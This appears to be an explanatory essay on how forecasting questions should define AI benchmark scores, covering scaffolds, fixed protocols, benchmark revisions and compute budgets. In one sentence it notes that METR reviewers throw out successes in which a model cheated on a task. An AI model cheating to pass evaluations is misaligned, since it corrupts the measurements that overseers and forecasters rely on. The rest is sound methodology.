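Manifold's *Can LLM generate a Lonpos puzzle solution before the end of 2025?* depends on a demonstration instead. In Lonpos, players fit bead-shaped pieces into a pyramid. The market resolves to yes if someone publicly posts a prompt of fewer than 300 words that makes a language model produce a correct solution, and others can repeat it. The prompt may include a picture, but it may not describe every piece, give step-by-step coding instructions or ask for a program that tries all the arrangements. The creator compared the permitted help to explaining the game to a child. After a trader asked about internet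 searches, the creator allowed them but added that the model must be able to produce at least ten solutions on request, so that it couldn't just copy one.

One posted prompt is enough to prove a yes, and anybody can check it, but a no would mean only that nobody had posted such a prompt by the deadline. Traders at one point put the chance of a yes at 5%, which could reflect doubts about the models or about whether anyone would bother to try.

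### GPT-4o and the ARC puzzles

The hardest case concerns ARC (now called ARC-AGI), a benchmark that the AI researcher François Chollet designed to resist memorisation. Each puzzle usually shows three pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The Manifold market *Will GPT4/Opus report >50% score on ARC in 2024?* was to settle on yes if there were "public demonstrations of GPT4 or Claude Opus solving at least 50%" of the puzzles that year.

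In June 2024 Greenblatt reported 50% with OpenAI's GPT-4o on the public test puzzles, after about six days of work. For each puzzle, Greenblatt's script went through four steps:

1. It showed GPT-4o the puzzle as images and as text, along with handwritten examples of step-by-step reasoning. Puzzles in which the grid changes size got one set of examples, and the rest got another.
2. It asked for a Python program that carries out the rule, and collected about 5,000 answers.
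3. It ran the programs on the puzzle's own example pairs and picked 12 promising ones. It showed GPT-4o what each had produced and asked for corrections, collecting about 3,000 in all.
4. It took the programs that got every example right, ran them on the new grid and submitted the three most common results. The puzzle counted as solved if any of the three was correct.

Greenblatt also reported how much each part of the method added:

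| Setup | Programs per puzzle | Puzzles solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 1,024 | 25 |
| Best prompt | 1,024 | 30 |
| Best prompt | 2,048 | 34 |
| Four prompts combined | 5,120 | 37 |
| Four prompts, then corrections | about 8,160 | 50 |

Each doubling of the number of programs added about 3 points. Greenblatt estimated that without corrections the best prompt would have needed 100,000 programs per puzzle to reach 50%, and the first prompt 1.5 million. These figures come from a random sample of 100 puzzles, so the standard error is about 5 points. The score was 51% in an earlier version and exactly 50% after Greenblatt fixed a bug.

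The score of exactly 50% immediately caused a problem because the market's title set the threshold at more than 50%, while its description set it at 50% or more. One trader asked why the market hadn't already settled on yes. The creator, who goes by Lonis, said the market was tracking a public leaderboard run by ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, where the top score was 42%. That score also came from Greenblatt's method, but Greenblatt had planned to submit a version with fewer programs per puzzle, and ARC Prize describes the submission as using 2,048.

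Other traders objected that GPT-4o had not solved the puzzles, because a script had done much of the work. One noted that ChatGPT's own leaderboard entry was 9%. But the creator had apparently said earlier that a hybrid of model and script would count, and at least one trader had bought because of that. When someone proposed annulling the market, the creator liked the comment, but later called the like accidental and pointed out that the benchmark's public rules allow hybrids. A trader replied that nobody doubted this, and that the dispute was over whether the market should accept them.

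While the market was still open, traders put the chance of a yes at 28%. The answer depended on which score and which wording applied:

| Reading of the question | Score (%) | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's reported result, "at least 50%" | 50 | Yes |
| Greenblatt's reported result, "more than 50%" | 50 | No |
| Best leaderboard score | 42 | No |
| ChatGPT's own leaderboard entry | 9 | No |

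The description and the creator's earlier statement both favour a yes. The description requires public demonstrations of a score of 50% or more, and mentions neither a leaderboard nor a ban on scripts. But the measurement is hardly precise enough to distinguish a yes from a no, because with a standard error of 5 points, the method's true score could be anywhere from about 40% to 60%.

A later record didn't help, because it used Claude 3.5 Sonnet rather than GPT-4 or Claude Opus. In *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*, Jeremy Berman describes reading Greenblatt's post and wondering whether existing models already had the ability and only had to be "poked and prodded enough". Berman reached 53.6% in December 2024 on puzzles that ARC Prize keeps unpublished. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists the cost of that run as $2,900, against $40,000 for Greenblatt's 43%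 on the same set. Greenblatt had predicted that expensive methods would soon get cheaper, and this one did within six months, although some of the saving may have come from the newer model.

### Did the model or the script solve them?

The Manifold trader Sasha Pomirkovany made the fullest case for resolving the question as no, arguing that people who read "Will X report a score on Y" imagine giving X the test and checking its answers. Pomirkovany would have accepted text versions of the grids, very detailed instructions, different prompts for different types of puzzle, and several tries with feedback. But Greenblatt's script also ran calculations to choose the best programs and used them to write new prompts. Pomirkovany argued that the intelligence in that strategy was Greenblatt's, since the script would fail on a heptagon-shaped grid until a human rewrote it.

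A trader called Sjeyua answered that no script could have reached 50% without the model. Greenblatt wrote the script once and ran it on every puzzle, so it couldn't contain the solutions. Either the script was somewhat intelligent, or it amplified intelligence already in GPT-4o, or ARC was a poor test of intelligence. Sjeyua wavered between settling on yes and settling at a percentage such as 75% or 85%. Pomirkovany replied that if the intelligence was in the script, the script should get the credit.

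Some of Pomirkovany's objections conflict with what Pomirkovany had already allowed. One complaint was that the script sorted puzzles into two groups, but it did so only to give each group its own prompt. Accepted results also commonly involve selecting among many outputs. Majority voting added almost 17 points to Minerva's record on MATH, and nobody credited those points to the voting code. Greenblatt's script did check programs against the example pairs, which a simple vote doesn't do, but every solver gets those pairs as part of the puzzle.

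A reader of the Redwood Research blog raised the same point with Greenblatt, suggesting that a generator of random programs would also solve every puzzle eventually and asking whether that would make it intelligent. Greenblatt answered that sampling from all possible programs wouldn't work nearly this well. A rough calculation supports this. A 3-by-3 grid in ten colours has 10⁹ possible forms, so the chance that 8,000 random guesses include the right one is about 8 in a million, and most ARC grids are bigger.

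Still, the random generator exposes a weakness in the existence argument. If a model has any chance of producing the right answer, enough samples and a perfect checker will eventually find it. Under a rule that allows unlimited attempts, nearly every model "can" do nearly everything a program can check. Greenblatt's 8,000 programs are far from that extreme, but the best-elicited rule by itself sets no limit on attempts.

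Asked who deserved the credit, Greenblatt wrote that "some credit goes to me and some to GPT4o". The result needed GPT-4o or a similar model, and it would have been much worse without careful optimisation. Greenblatt compared the prompts to schooling. He compared the text versions of the grids to aids for a blind person, since GPT-4o often misread the colours in the images. But he conceded that a system built around a person can remove most of the interesting thinking from a task.

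Greenblatt also argued that GPT-4o itself contributed something important. Chollet had said that language models don't learn anything new while in use. Greenblatt replied that solving half of these puzzles takes at least a little learning on each one, and that picking from a few thousand programs is too simple to count as learning. He concluded that the learning must have happened in the model as it read the examples. Chollet's side called the method "neurosymbolic" because it combines a neural network with exact program search, and Chollet had long said that such a search needs a good network to guide it. A reply under Greenblatt's post was that human programmers are also much worse without a Python interpreter but still get credit for their software.

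The two sides' evidence is compatible. ChatGPT scored 9% without the script, but the script would have had no programs to choose from without ChatGPT. When a result depends on both parts, no calculation can divide it into a share for each, so whoever writes the question has to say which kinds of help count.

ARC Prize has since drawn such a line for its newer benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, in which AI agents learn to play small games without instructions. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) shows why a line is necessary. Its authors released a harness that replays recorded human moves and scores 100% on every public game. Any model connected to it would get full marks, so if a question counted the best score under any harness, every model would tie.

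Less extreme help can also matter a lot. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. On another game, it scored 0.0% both ways. A harness that uncovered a general ability would probably have raised the second game's score too, though two games are little evidence. ARC Prize therefore decided to keep such harnesses off its official leaderboard. The Decoder reported that the foundation wants to measure the model's intelligence, not the human intelligence that goes into a task-specific system.

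This policy soon ran into a different problem. ARC Prize had scored OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8%. OpenAI then got 38.3% by turning on two settings, one that keeps the model's reasoning between moves and one that summarises old material when a session gets long. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepted these settings because OpenAI offered them to all its customers and hadn't developed them for the benchmark. He still ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format.

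The foundation now publishes two scores. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports 62.7% with a minimal harness that is the same for every company, and 99.9% with OpenAI's own tools for managing long sessions. The article also describes runs in which Astra could write and run its own code, and treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

By Chollet's test, the 2024 market would resolve to no, because Greenblatt wrote the prompts and grid descriptions specifically for ARC. The test is clearer than arguing over who did the thinking, because one can usually find out why somebody built a tool and who else can use it. But it excludes much of what a risk planner wants to know, because a criminal may need a model for only one task and can use a scaffold that works for nothing else.

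Traders had the same argument in April 2026, on Manifold's *Which lab will be the first to reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* Its creator leaned towards excluding third-party scaffolds, so that the market wouldn't become a race to submit one for verification. A trader objected that nobody could define "scaffolding" objectively. The creator admitted having argued for the opposite reading in an earlier market.

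### Giving the question an end

If a question counts every later result, a "no" is never final and a numerical answer is always provisional, because somebody may find a better prompt next year. The usual remedy is to set one date for the model and another for the method. A question might cover models released by 30 June 2027 and count scores published by 30 June 2029. Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* did this on a small scale by allowing one month after the 2025 contest for people to report a result.

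Somebody still has to run the test before the second date, which is also a problem with the deadline rule. A long window makes this less likely to matter, but forecasters then wait longer for their results. The right length depends on how soon after a model's release most improvements appear.

The best score can also rise when nothing has improved, because it is the maximum of several noisy measurements. Suppose ten teams had each tested a method as good as Greenblatt's on their own random set of 100 puzzles, with a standard error of 5 points. The highest of the ten scores would on average be almost 8 points above the method's true score. Christiano's rule prevents this within a single company by banning it from making a hundred attempts and reporting the best one, but he let a hundred companies make one attempt each. On a fixed benchmark, a question writer can require the winning method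 to repeat its score on new tasks.

Fresh tasks also help against leakage. An old model's weights can't pick up test answers after release, but people who write its prompts and scaffolds can study the published tasks for years. A commenter under Greenblatt's post wrote that the previous ARC record-holder solved 54% of the public puzzles but only 37% of a private set. The private puzzles were probably harder, so overfitting may not explain the whole gap. The commenter expected Greenblatt's score to fall well below 50% on private puzzles too. Greenblatt's method then scored 43% on a new unpublished set and 42% on the public one, which suggests that neither the script nor GPT-4o had benefited much from earlier exposure to the public puzzles.

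ARC Prize accepts a new high score on the original ARC puzzles only if the scores on the public and unpublished puzzles are within 10 percentage points of each other. To test a hosted model, however, ARC Prize has to send the unpublished puzzles to the company that runs the model. It requires these companies not to keep the data, but admits that some may leak over time, and releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year. The test set for an open-ended question has to stay secret for as long as people keep looking for better methods.

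An Olympiad has new problems every year, so a question writer can get the same protection by setting a release deadline. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* counted only models that the public could use before the contest, to limit how much the problems could influence the model. A trader pointed out a drawback, which is that a company might have a gold-medal model in July but need several more months to prepare it for release.

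Greenblatt combined several of these limits in the Manifold question *By when will 85% be reached on the public evaluation set*. A result counts from the date somebody first reports the method, even if the formal submission comes much later. Greenblatt excludes methods that look heavily overfit when tested on the unpublished puzzles, and also caps the running cost. The cap apparently excluded OpenAI's o3, which had passed 85%.

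Changing the dates or test sets doesn't help if the model is no longer available. OpenAI shut down text-davinci-002 in January 2024, so nobody outside the company can now improve on its 93.0%. People can keep testing a model with downloadable weights, so its best score may overtake that of an equally capable model whose owner has withdrawn it. A question writer can avoid this by covering only downloadable models, but that leaves out most of the strongest ones. The alternative is to settle the question with someone's estimate, as Pfau did, though nobody can check it.

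## Settling on a score under a fixed test procedure

A fixed-protocol question specifies the test's tasks, prompt, tools and amount of computation before anyone forecasts. It settles on the score from that test, even if people later find better prompts.

The argument for the rule starts from B(M, H), the score of model M under harness H. If two models are tested under different harnesses, the gap between their scores reflects both the models and the harnesses. If both are tested under the same harness H₀, the gap B(M₂, H₀) − B(M₁, H₀) comes from the models, apart from random noise. A forecaster who has studied how fast models improve then doesn't also have to guess how much a company will spend to set a record, or whether somebody will think of a better scaffold.

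A fixed protocol also stops forecasters from influencing the result, because only the prompt in the question counts. Under the best-elicited rule, a trader who has bet on a high score can spend a week improving the prompt, but one who has bet on a low score has no comparable way to lower the score. If traders disagree about the result under a fixed protocol, anyone with access to the model and the tasks can rerun the test.

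### What the protocol has to specify

FrontierMath shows how much detail this takes. The benchmark consists of several hundred original mathematics problems, and a typical one takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* sets out the procedure:

| What to fix | Epoch AI's choice for FrontierMath |
|---|---|
| Task version | Version 2, of 12 June 2026: 295 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 43 harder ones in Tier 4, with all but twelve kept private |
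| Prompt | One published text for every problem |
| Tools | Python, with eight extra libraries at stated versions and 30 seconds per run |
| Token budget | 1,000,000 tokens, with a forced answer after 660,000 |
| Attempts | One submitted answer per problem, worth 1 point or 0 |
| Tester | Epoch AI, using code that it has published |

(Tokens are the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that a model reads and writes.)

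Some of these small details can affect the score. Epoch AI makes the model submit an answer before its budget runs out, because a model that reasons at great length might otherwise never answer. The prompt also tells the model that its code will run on ordinary 2025 hardware, since a faster computer could check more cases in 30 seconds.

A question about a named model also has to specify either the reasoning level or that the best-scoring level counts, because users can choose how much reasoning many models do before answering. Epoch AI's sample log, for instance, shows OpenAI's o4-mini at high effort.

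### Questions that fix only part of the test

Few forecasting questions specify this much. Some borrow the rules of a contest. Manifold's *ARC-AGI-2 Top Score >=50% in 2025?* was to settle on the score of the winner of the $75,000 Top Score Prize in that year's ARC Prize contest. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder successor to the grid puzzles that Greenblatt tackled with GPT-4o.

One trader noticed that the title seemed to cover any AI system, while the prize required entries to be open source and use only about $50 of computing. The trader asked whether a lab that reached 50% under other conditions would count, and the creator replied that it wouldn't, provided they had both understood the prize correctly. At one point, traders put the chance of a yes at 17%.

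The contest fixed the tasks, the budget and the tester, but entrants could use any method within those limits. This arrangement is convenient for a question writer because the organisers enforce the budget and announce a winner on a known schedule. But the winning score is a poor guide to what the strongest models can do, because their owners won't publish them as open source and their running costs may exceed the limit.

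Manifold's *Will GPT-5 be able to solve A::B system puzzles consistently* fixed the prompt instead. The puzzles come from a social media post by Victor Taelin, who wrote that GPT models would never solve them. Each puzzle is a row of the symbols A#, #A, B# and #B. When the # signs of two neighbouring symbols face each other, the solver deletes the pair if the letters match and swaps the two symbols if they don't. The solver repeats this until no # signs face each other.

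The market's rules required the text of Taelin's prompt word for word, apart from the puzzle. They also required puzzles of at least 20 symbols (Taelin's had seven) and banned outside tools, such as a program that does the rewriting. One trader bought yes because somebody had already solved the puzzle with Claude Opus. Another pointed out that the solution relied on a specially engineered prompt, "comically long and verbose" for such a simple problem, so it wouldn't count.

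Even with the wording fixed, the creator had to judge whether GPT-5 solved the puzzles with "good consistency". The criteria gave no number of attempts and no pass mark, so two people could run the same prompt, see the same results and disagree about whether GPT-5 had met the standard.

A comment under this market also hints at the main weakness of fixed prompts. A trader suspected that models struggled partly because of how they split the # symbols into tokens. The trader replaced the symbols with A, B, C and D, added a few instructions, and found that GPT-4 made only one mistake. If the trader is right, Taelin's exact prompt partly tests how well a model reads an awkward notation. One informal trial can't confirm that, and the added instructions may also have helped.

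### When one procedure suits some models badly

When two models are both tested with harness H₀, the gap between their scores still includes any difference in how well they work with H₀. Model A can beat model B under H₀ even if B would win when each used its best harness. This worry came up over Epoch AI's tests of OpenAI's models on FrontierMath.

OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 with a FrontierMath score of over 25%. When Epoch AI tested the released model in April 2025, it got about 10%. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*, Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful internal scaffold, more computing per problem or a different subset of the problems. Epoch AI also used an updated release of the benchmark. OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's result.

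The model had probably changed too. Dataconomy reported that the public o3 was tuned for chat and product use, and had less computing power than the version OpenAI tested in December. OpenAI's Mark Chen had said at the time that the 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings". Because the tests differed in so many ways, nobody can tell how much of the 15-point gap came from Epoch AI's scaffold.

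The earlier case of o3-mini is better evidence, because both organisations tested it at high reasoning effort. OpenAI reported over 32% with a Python tool, the figure that Manifold traders later argued about, and Epoch AI's scaffold got 11%. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a LessWrong post, also notes that OpenAI reported nearly the same score on the hardest problems (28%) as on the full set, whereas Epoch AI, testing o3-mini at medium effort, found a much higher score on the easiest tier than on the other two. Epoch AI gave the same three possible explanations as it later did for o3, and said it lacked full insight into OpenAI's methods.

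The choice of procedure could also change which model ranks first. Crouse reported in *OpenAI's o3* that Epoch AI's ranking at the time had one of OpenAI's o4 models first with 15% to 19%, o3-mini second and o3 third. The order of the last two means little, because the gap between them is smaller than the standard error of a 10% score on about 300 problems, which is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 300), or 1.7 points. But if OpenAI's own figures of 32% for o3-mini and 25% for o3 had been used, both would have beaten the o4 model.

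Naming Epoch AI as the source doesn't fully settle o3's score either, because Epoch AI tested the model more than once, with a highest result of about 18.7%. Question writers have to specify which run counts, or at least which settings.

It also matters who runs the test. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and paid for 300 of the benchmark's problems. OpenAI has exclusive access to a subset of the problems, so it can test its own models on them however it likes, while its competitors can't use them. An independent tester with one procedure tests every company's models under the same conditions, even if those conditions don't produce any model's best score.

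Manifold's market *What will be true of the SOTA AI on the FrontierMath benchmark* listed statements about whichever system was best at the end of 2025, such as that OpenAI had developed it. In November 2025, the market's creator asked whether to rely on Epoch AI's evaluation, "which has a weaker scaffold", or on the highest reported score. One trader had assumed it would be the highest reported score. The creator hoped the two scores would agree. If they didn't, the creator planned to ask someone uninvolved to guess which model was truly the best.

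The market settled on an OpenAI model from the GPT series. If the sources had disagreed, traders would have had to predict a stranger's guess, much as Pfau's traders had to predict Pfau's opinion. Choosing Epoch AI's procedure at the start would have avoided this, but then the market would have been about which model does best with Epoch AI's tools.

### METR's time horizon

A weak scaffold doesn't distort a comparison if it lowers every model's result by the same proportion. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has tested whether this holds for its best-known measure. It introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, counted in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR calculates it as follows:

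1. It pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. It has the AI system attempt every task several times.
3. It fits a curve to the results. If a task takes humans time t, the predicted chance of success is p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β). METR chooses the values of h and β that fit each model best.
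4. It reads the 50% horizon off the curve. When t equals h, p is one half, so the horizon is h.

The value of β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For a model with h = 2 hours and β = 1, the predicted chance of success is 80% on a half-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour task. Its 80% time horizon is therefore half an hour.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its staff choose a scaffold for each new model by trying out scaffolds on a small development set, then run the model on a separate, larger set of tasks. METR fixes the selection method rather than the scaffold, which should reduce the number of bad matches between scaffolds and models. The separate set prevents staff from tuning the scaffold to the tasks that count. However, the score depends partly on staff judgement, and reviewers also decide which successes to throw out because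 the model cheated.

When METR moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to the widely used Inspect, METR compared the two on the same tasks:

| Model | 50% horizon with Vivaria (minutes) | 50% horizon with Inspect (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 |

The switch affected some models more than others. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 1.3 times o3's with Vivaria and 2.1 times with Inspect. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria, which METR took as evidence that they were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold. But the estimates are imprecise, and when METR ran GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 on a newer set of tasks, the two programs gave almost the same horizons. The ranking of the five models also stayed the same, so a poor match seems to be a modest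 problem here. On FrontierMath, by contrast, OpenAI's figure for o3-mini was three times Epoch AI's.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of this measure from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes AI experts, superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) and members of the public. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked the panel for the longest 80% time horizon that any model would achieve by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

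On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was already above the public's median and close to the other two, with more than seven months of the year left. Only people who answered in the last three days could have seen this result.

The panel also had to forecast which models METR would test and how soon. METR usually needs at least one to two weeks for an evaluation and doesn't promise to test every notable model. In May 2026 it had published no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. Like the deadline rule, a fixed procedure leaves a gap between what models can do and what the published results show, and it can widen that gap because only one organisation's results count.

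### When the tester revises the test

In January 2026 METR replaced the first version of its measure, Time Horizon 1.0, with Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, which took the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take humans eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR then estimated the horizons of 14 models again, including these:

| Model | Version 1.0 (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
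|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

METR attributes these changes mainly to the new tasks and to random noise, and only slightly to the new software. Most of the new estimates fall within the old margins of error, but the changes can still reverse the answer to a forecasting question. METR's estimate for GPT-5 rose from 2 hours 18 minutes under version 1.0 to 3 hours 34 minutes under version 1.1, although nobody had retrained the model or found a better prompt for it. If a question written in December 2025 had asked whether this estimate would be above three hours at the end of February, the answer would be no under version 1.0 and yes under version 1.1.

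Comparisons between models also changed. The November GPT-4 had a horizon 57% longer than the March GPT-4 under version 1.0, but the two are nearly equal under version 1.1.

Because the oldest of these models fell and the newer ones rose, the trend became steeper. METR had estimated that the longest horizon doubled every 165 days among models released since 2023, and the new version cut this to 131 days. Consider a forecaster who took Claude Opus 4.5's horizon and extended the trend by a year:

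- With version 1.0: 289 × 2^(365/165) ≈ 1,340 minutes, or 22 hours.
- With version 1.1: 320 × 2^(365/131) ≈ 2,210 minutes, or 37 hours.

If progress exactly follows the newer trend and the question settles on version 1.1, the forecast of 22 hours is about 40% too low. The same method applied to the new data would have given the right answer, even though the forecaster would seem to have underestimated AI progress. Most of the difference comes from the shorter doubling time, since the starting point rose by only 11%.

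A real forecast fared somewhat better. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reviews predictions that Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made on 14 January, before the revision. Cotra expected a 50% horizon of 24 hours at the end of 2026, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. The forecast started from the slower trend since 2019. METR's estimate of that trend stayed at a doubling every 196 days, but only because METR kept the old figures for models from before 2023.

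Even so, version 1.1 may not settle Cotra's forecast. By March, METR had put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

METR also had to correct an error in its software, which until 3 March 2026 penalised steep curves and so made every curve a little too flat. Strong models succeed at most of the tasks, and a flatter curve fitted to those successes falls to 50% at a longer task length, so their horizons came out too long. METR reported that the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. A model listed at 15 hours on 2 March could have been listed at 12 hours the next day, with no change in its task results.

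The method of analysis is therefore part of the protocol, and METR's note shows how much other reasonable choices would change the score. Leaving out the publicly available tasks would lower Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Fitting other kinds of curve would lower recent models' horizons by up to 35%. Better performance could even have lowered the score. If Opus 4.6 had succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon would have dropped from 12 hours to 9, because the curve could then have been steeper.

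*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) fitted a more flexible curve than METR's to results from 26 AI systems, and this curve better predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting. The paper also showed that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

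A question about the rate of growth would avoid some of these problems. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis tested, whereas a systematic error in the human completion times could change individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the January revision shortened the doubling time by a fifth because METR changed the tasks, and forecasters can't avoid that problem by choosing a different curve. METR conceded that month that it has never precisely defined the range of tasks its set represents, and that reasonable ways of extending the set could produce quite different trends.

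FrontierMath had an even larger revision. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released on 12 June, repaired 135 problems and removed 12, which together made up 42% of the original set. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that models ranked in much the same order as before but that all of them scored higher. Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4.

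Errors like these can cap the score. If a third of the answer keys had been wrong, a system that solved every problem correctly would have scored 67%. A forecast that some system would pass 80% in 2026 could then have been impossible to fulfill in May but easy to fulfill after the revision in June. The revision would have had little effect on a question about which model would lead.

### Naming a version, or running two

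The simplest remedy is to name the version in the question, as in "METR's Time Horizon 1.1" or "FrontierMath version 2". Forecasters then know which series of past results to extend. But the benchmark's maintainer may stop scoring new models under the named version. METR still shows its version 1.0 results beside the newer ones, but calculated them only for models up to November 2025. A question about the longest version 1.0 time horizon at the end of 2026 would have no models from 2026 to count.

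Someone can prevent this by running both the old test and the new one on new models. This takes the tester more time, and the old test may be too easy to measure new models usefully. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of METR's confidence interval was 4.4 times the estimate under version 1.0 of the test and 2.3 times under version 1.1, which had more long tasks. Version 1.0 would have measured later models even less precisely.

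It would take less work to run both versions on a few models and use the results to convert old forecasts, but no single conversion factor fits METR's 14 re-estimated models, whose estimates changed by between −57% and +55%. Among the strongest models, GPT-5's estimate rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. Both versions also have to be run while the models are still available. METR had to leave some older models out of the revision because their owners had withdrawn them, and others, such as GPT-3, because they would have needed a substantially different scaffold.

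Corrections to the analysis are much easier to handle than changes to the tasks. METR publishes its code and data, so anyone can rerun an earlier version of the calculation on the same results. Question writers can therefore specify the code version in use when the question opens, and whether later fixes to outright mistakes count. They usually should, since forecasters were trying to predict the result of the stated method, and a programming error isn't part of that method.

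A long-running question also needs a fallback, because the tester may abandon the measure. The LEAP survey asked when a model would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours, and the median answers were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. METR has since changed the test again, publishing *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of the new tasks, models designed AI evaluations, and the METR staff who scored them considered none useful.

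LEAP's question about the end of 2026 could have different answers under version 1.1 and the November update. By 2030, METR may not publish a time horizon at all. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* suggests that at some point the measure won't be worth maintaining in its original form, and that many possible replacements wouldn't use human hours. A question writer can plan for this by naming a successor test, settling on the last result under the named version, or annulling the question if METR stops publishing before the closing date. Annulling is the safest choice for a threshold that no model has reached, because the last published result can't show whether a later model would have passed it.

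## Allowing any method within limits on cost and date

A fixed protocol leaves out better methods found later, while the best-elicited rule counts them however much they cost. A compromise is to accept any prompt, tool or scaffold that stays within a stated budget and meets a stated date. AI Digest's forecasting surveys for 2025 and 2026 contain the most developed version of this rule, and some Manifold markets copy their text.

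One of them, Manifold's *What will be the best normalized score achieved*, reproduces the 2025 rule for RE-Bench. It accepts any AI system that operates within "realistic deployment constraints" and meets two conditions:

- The system has no systematic unfair advantage over the people whose results the survey uses for comparison. If those people couldn't use the internet, for example, the system can't either.
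- The system uses no more computing power than someone could buy with the wages of a person who does the same task equally well.

A wage is a sensible budget for a question about practical use, because an employer gains little from an AI system that costs more than its staff. Unlike a fixed sum, it also grows with the difficulty of the task. ARC Prize used a fixed sum of $10,000 for its public leaderboard in 2024. Chollet said in a statement that Willison (2024) reposted that OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the ARC puzzles within that limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. Checking a fixed limit takes only the bill, while checking a wage-based one also takes an estimate of what people would charge.

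On long tasks, a wage-based budget can be very generous, because a month's salary pays for a great many attempts. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* applies roughly the same limit to software tasks whose results are easy to check. It tentatively estimates that, as of March 2026, the task length at which well-elicited public models could complete half of such tasks was somewhere between a month and several years of human work. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 at about that time was 12 hours. The two figures cover different tasks, so the budget explains only part of the gap.

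### Turning wages into a budget

The 2025 rule didn't explain how to compare costs on a benchmark where the AI system solves some tasks and fails others. The 2026 version, reproduced in Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, gives a calculation in three steps:

1. Estimate what it would cost to have people solve each task, and rank the tasks by that cost. If people fail at a task, include the extra money they would need to succeed.
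2. If the AI system solves N% of the tasks, add up the human costs of the cheapest N%.
3. For every task that the system didn't solve, add the highest cost found among that cheapest N%.

The total is the most that the system may spend on the whole benchmark. If the human costs in ascending order are c₁, c₂, …, cₙ and the system solves m tasks, the budget is

B = (c₁ + … + cₘ) + (n − m) × cₘ.

The last term accounts for the time people spend on problems they don't solve. The budget equals what an employer would pay if people worked on each task until they solved it or used up cₘ.

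For example, suppose a benchmark has ten tasks, and paying people to solve them would cost $50, $50, $100, $100, $200, $300, $400, $800, $2,000 and $5,000, respectively.

| Tasks the AI system solves | Human cost of that many cheapest tasks | Charge for unsolved tasks | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | $800 | 4 × $300 = $1,200 | $2,000 |
| 7 | $1,200 | 3 × $400 = $1,200 | $2,400 |
| 8 | $2,000 | 2 × $800 = $1,600 | $3,600 |
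| 9 | $4,000 | 1 × $2,000 = $2,000 | $6,000 |
| 10 | $9,000 | $0 | $9,000 |

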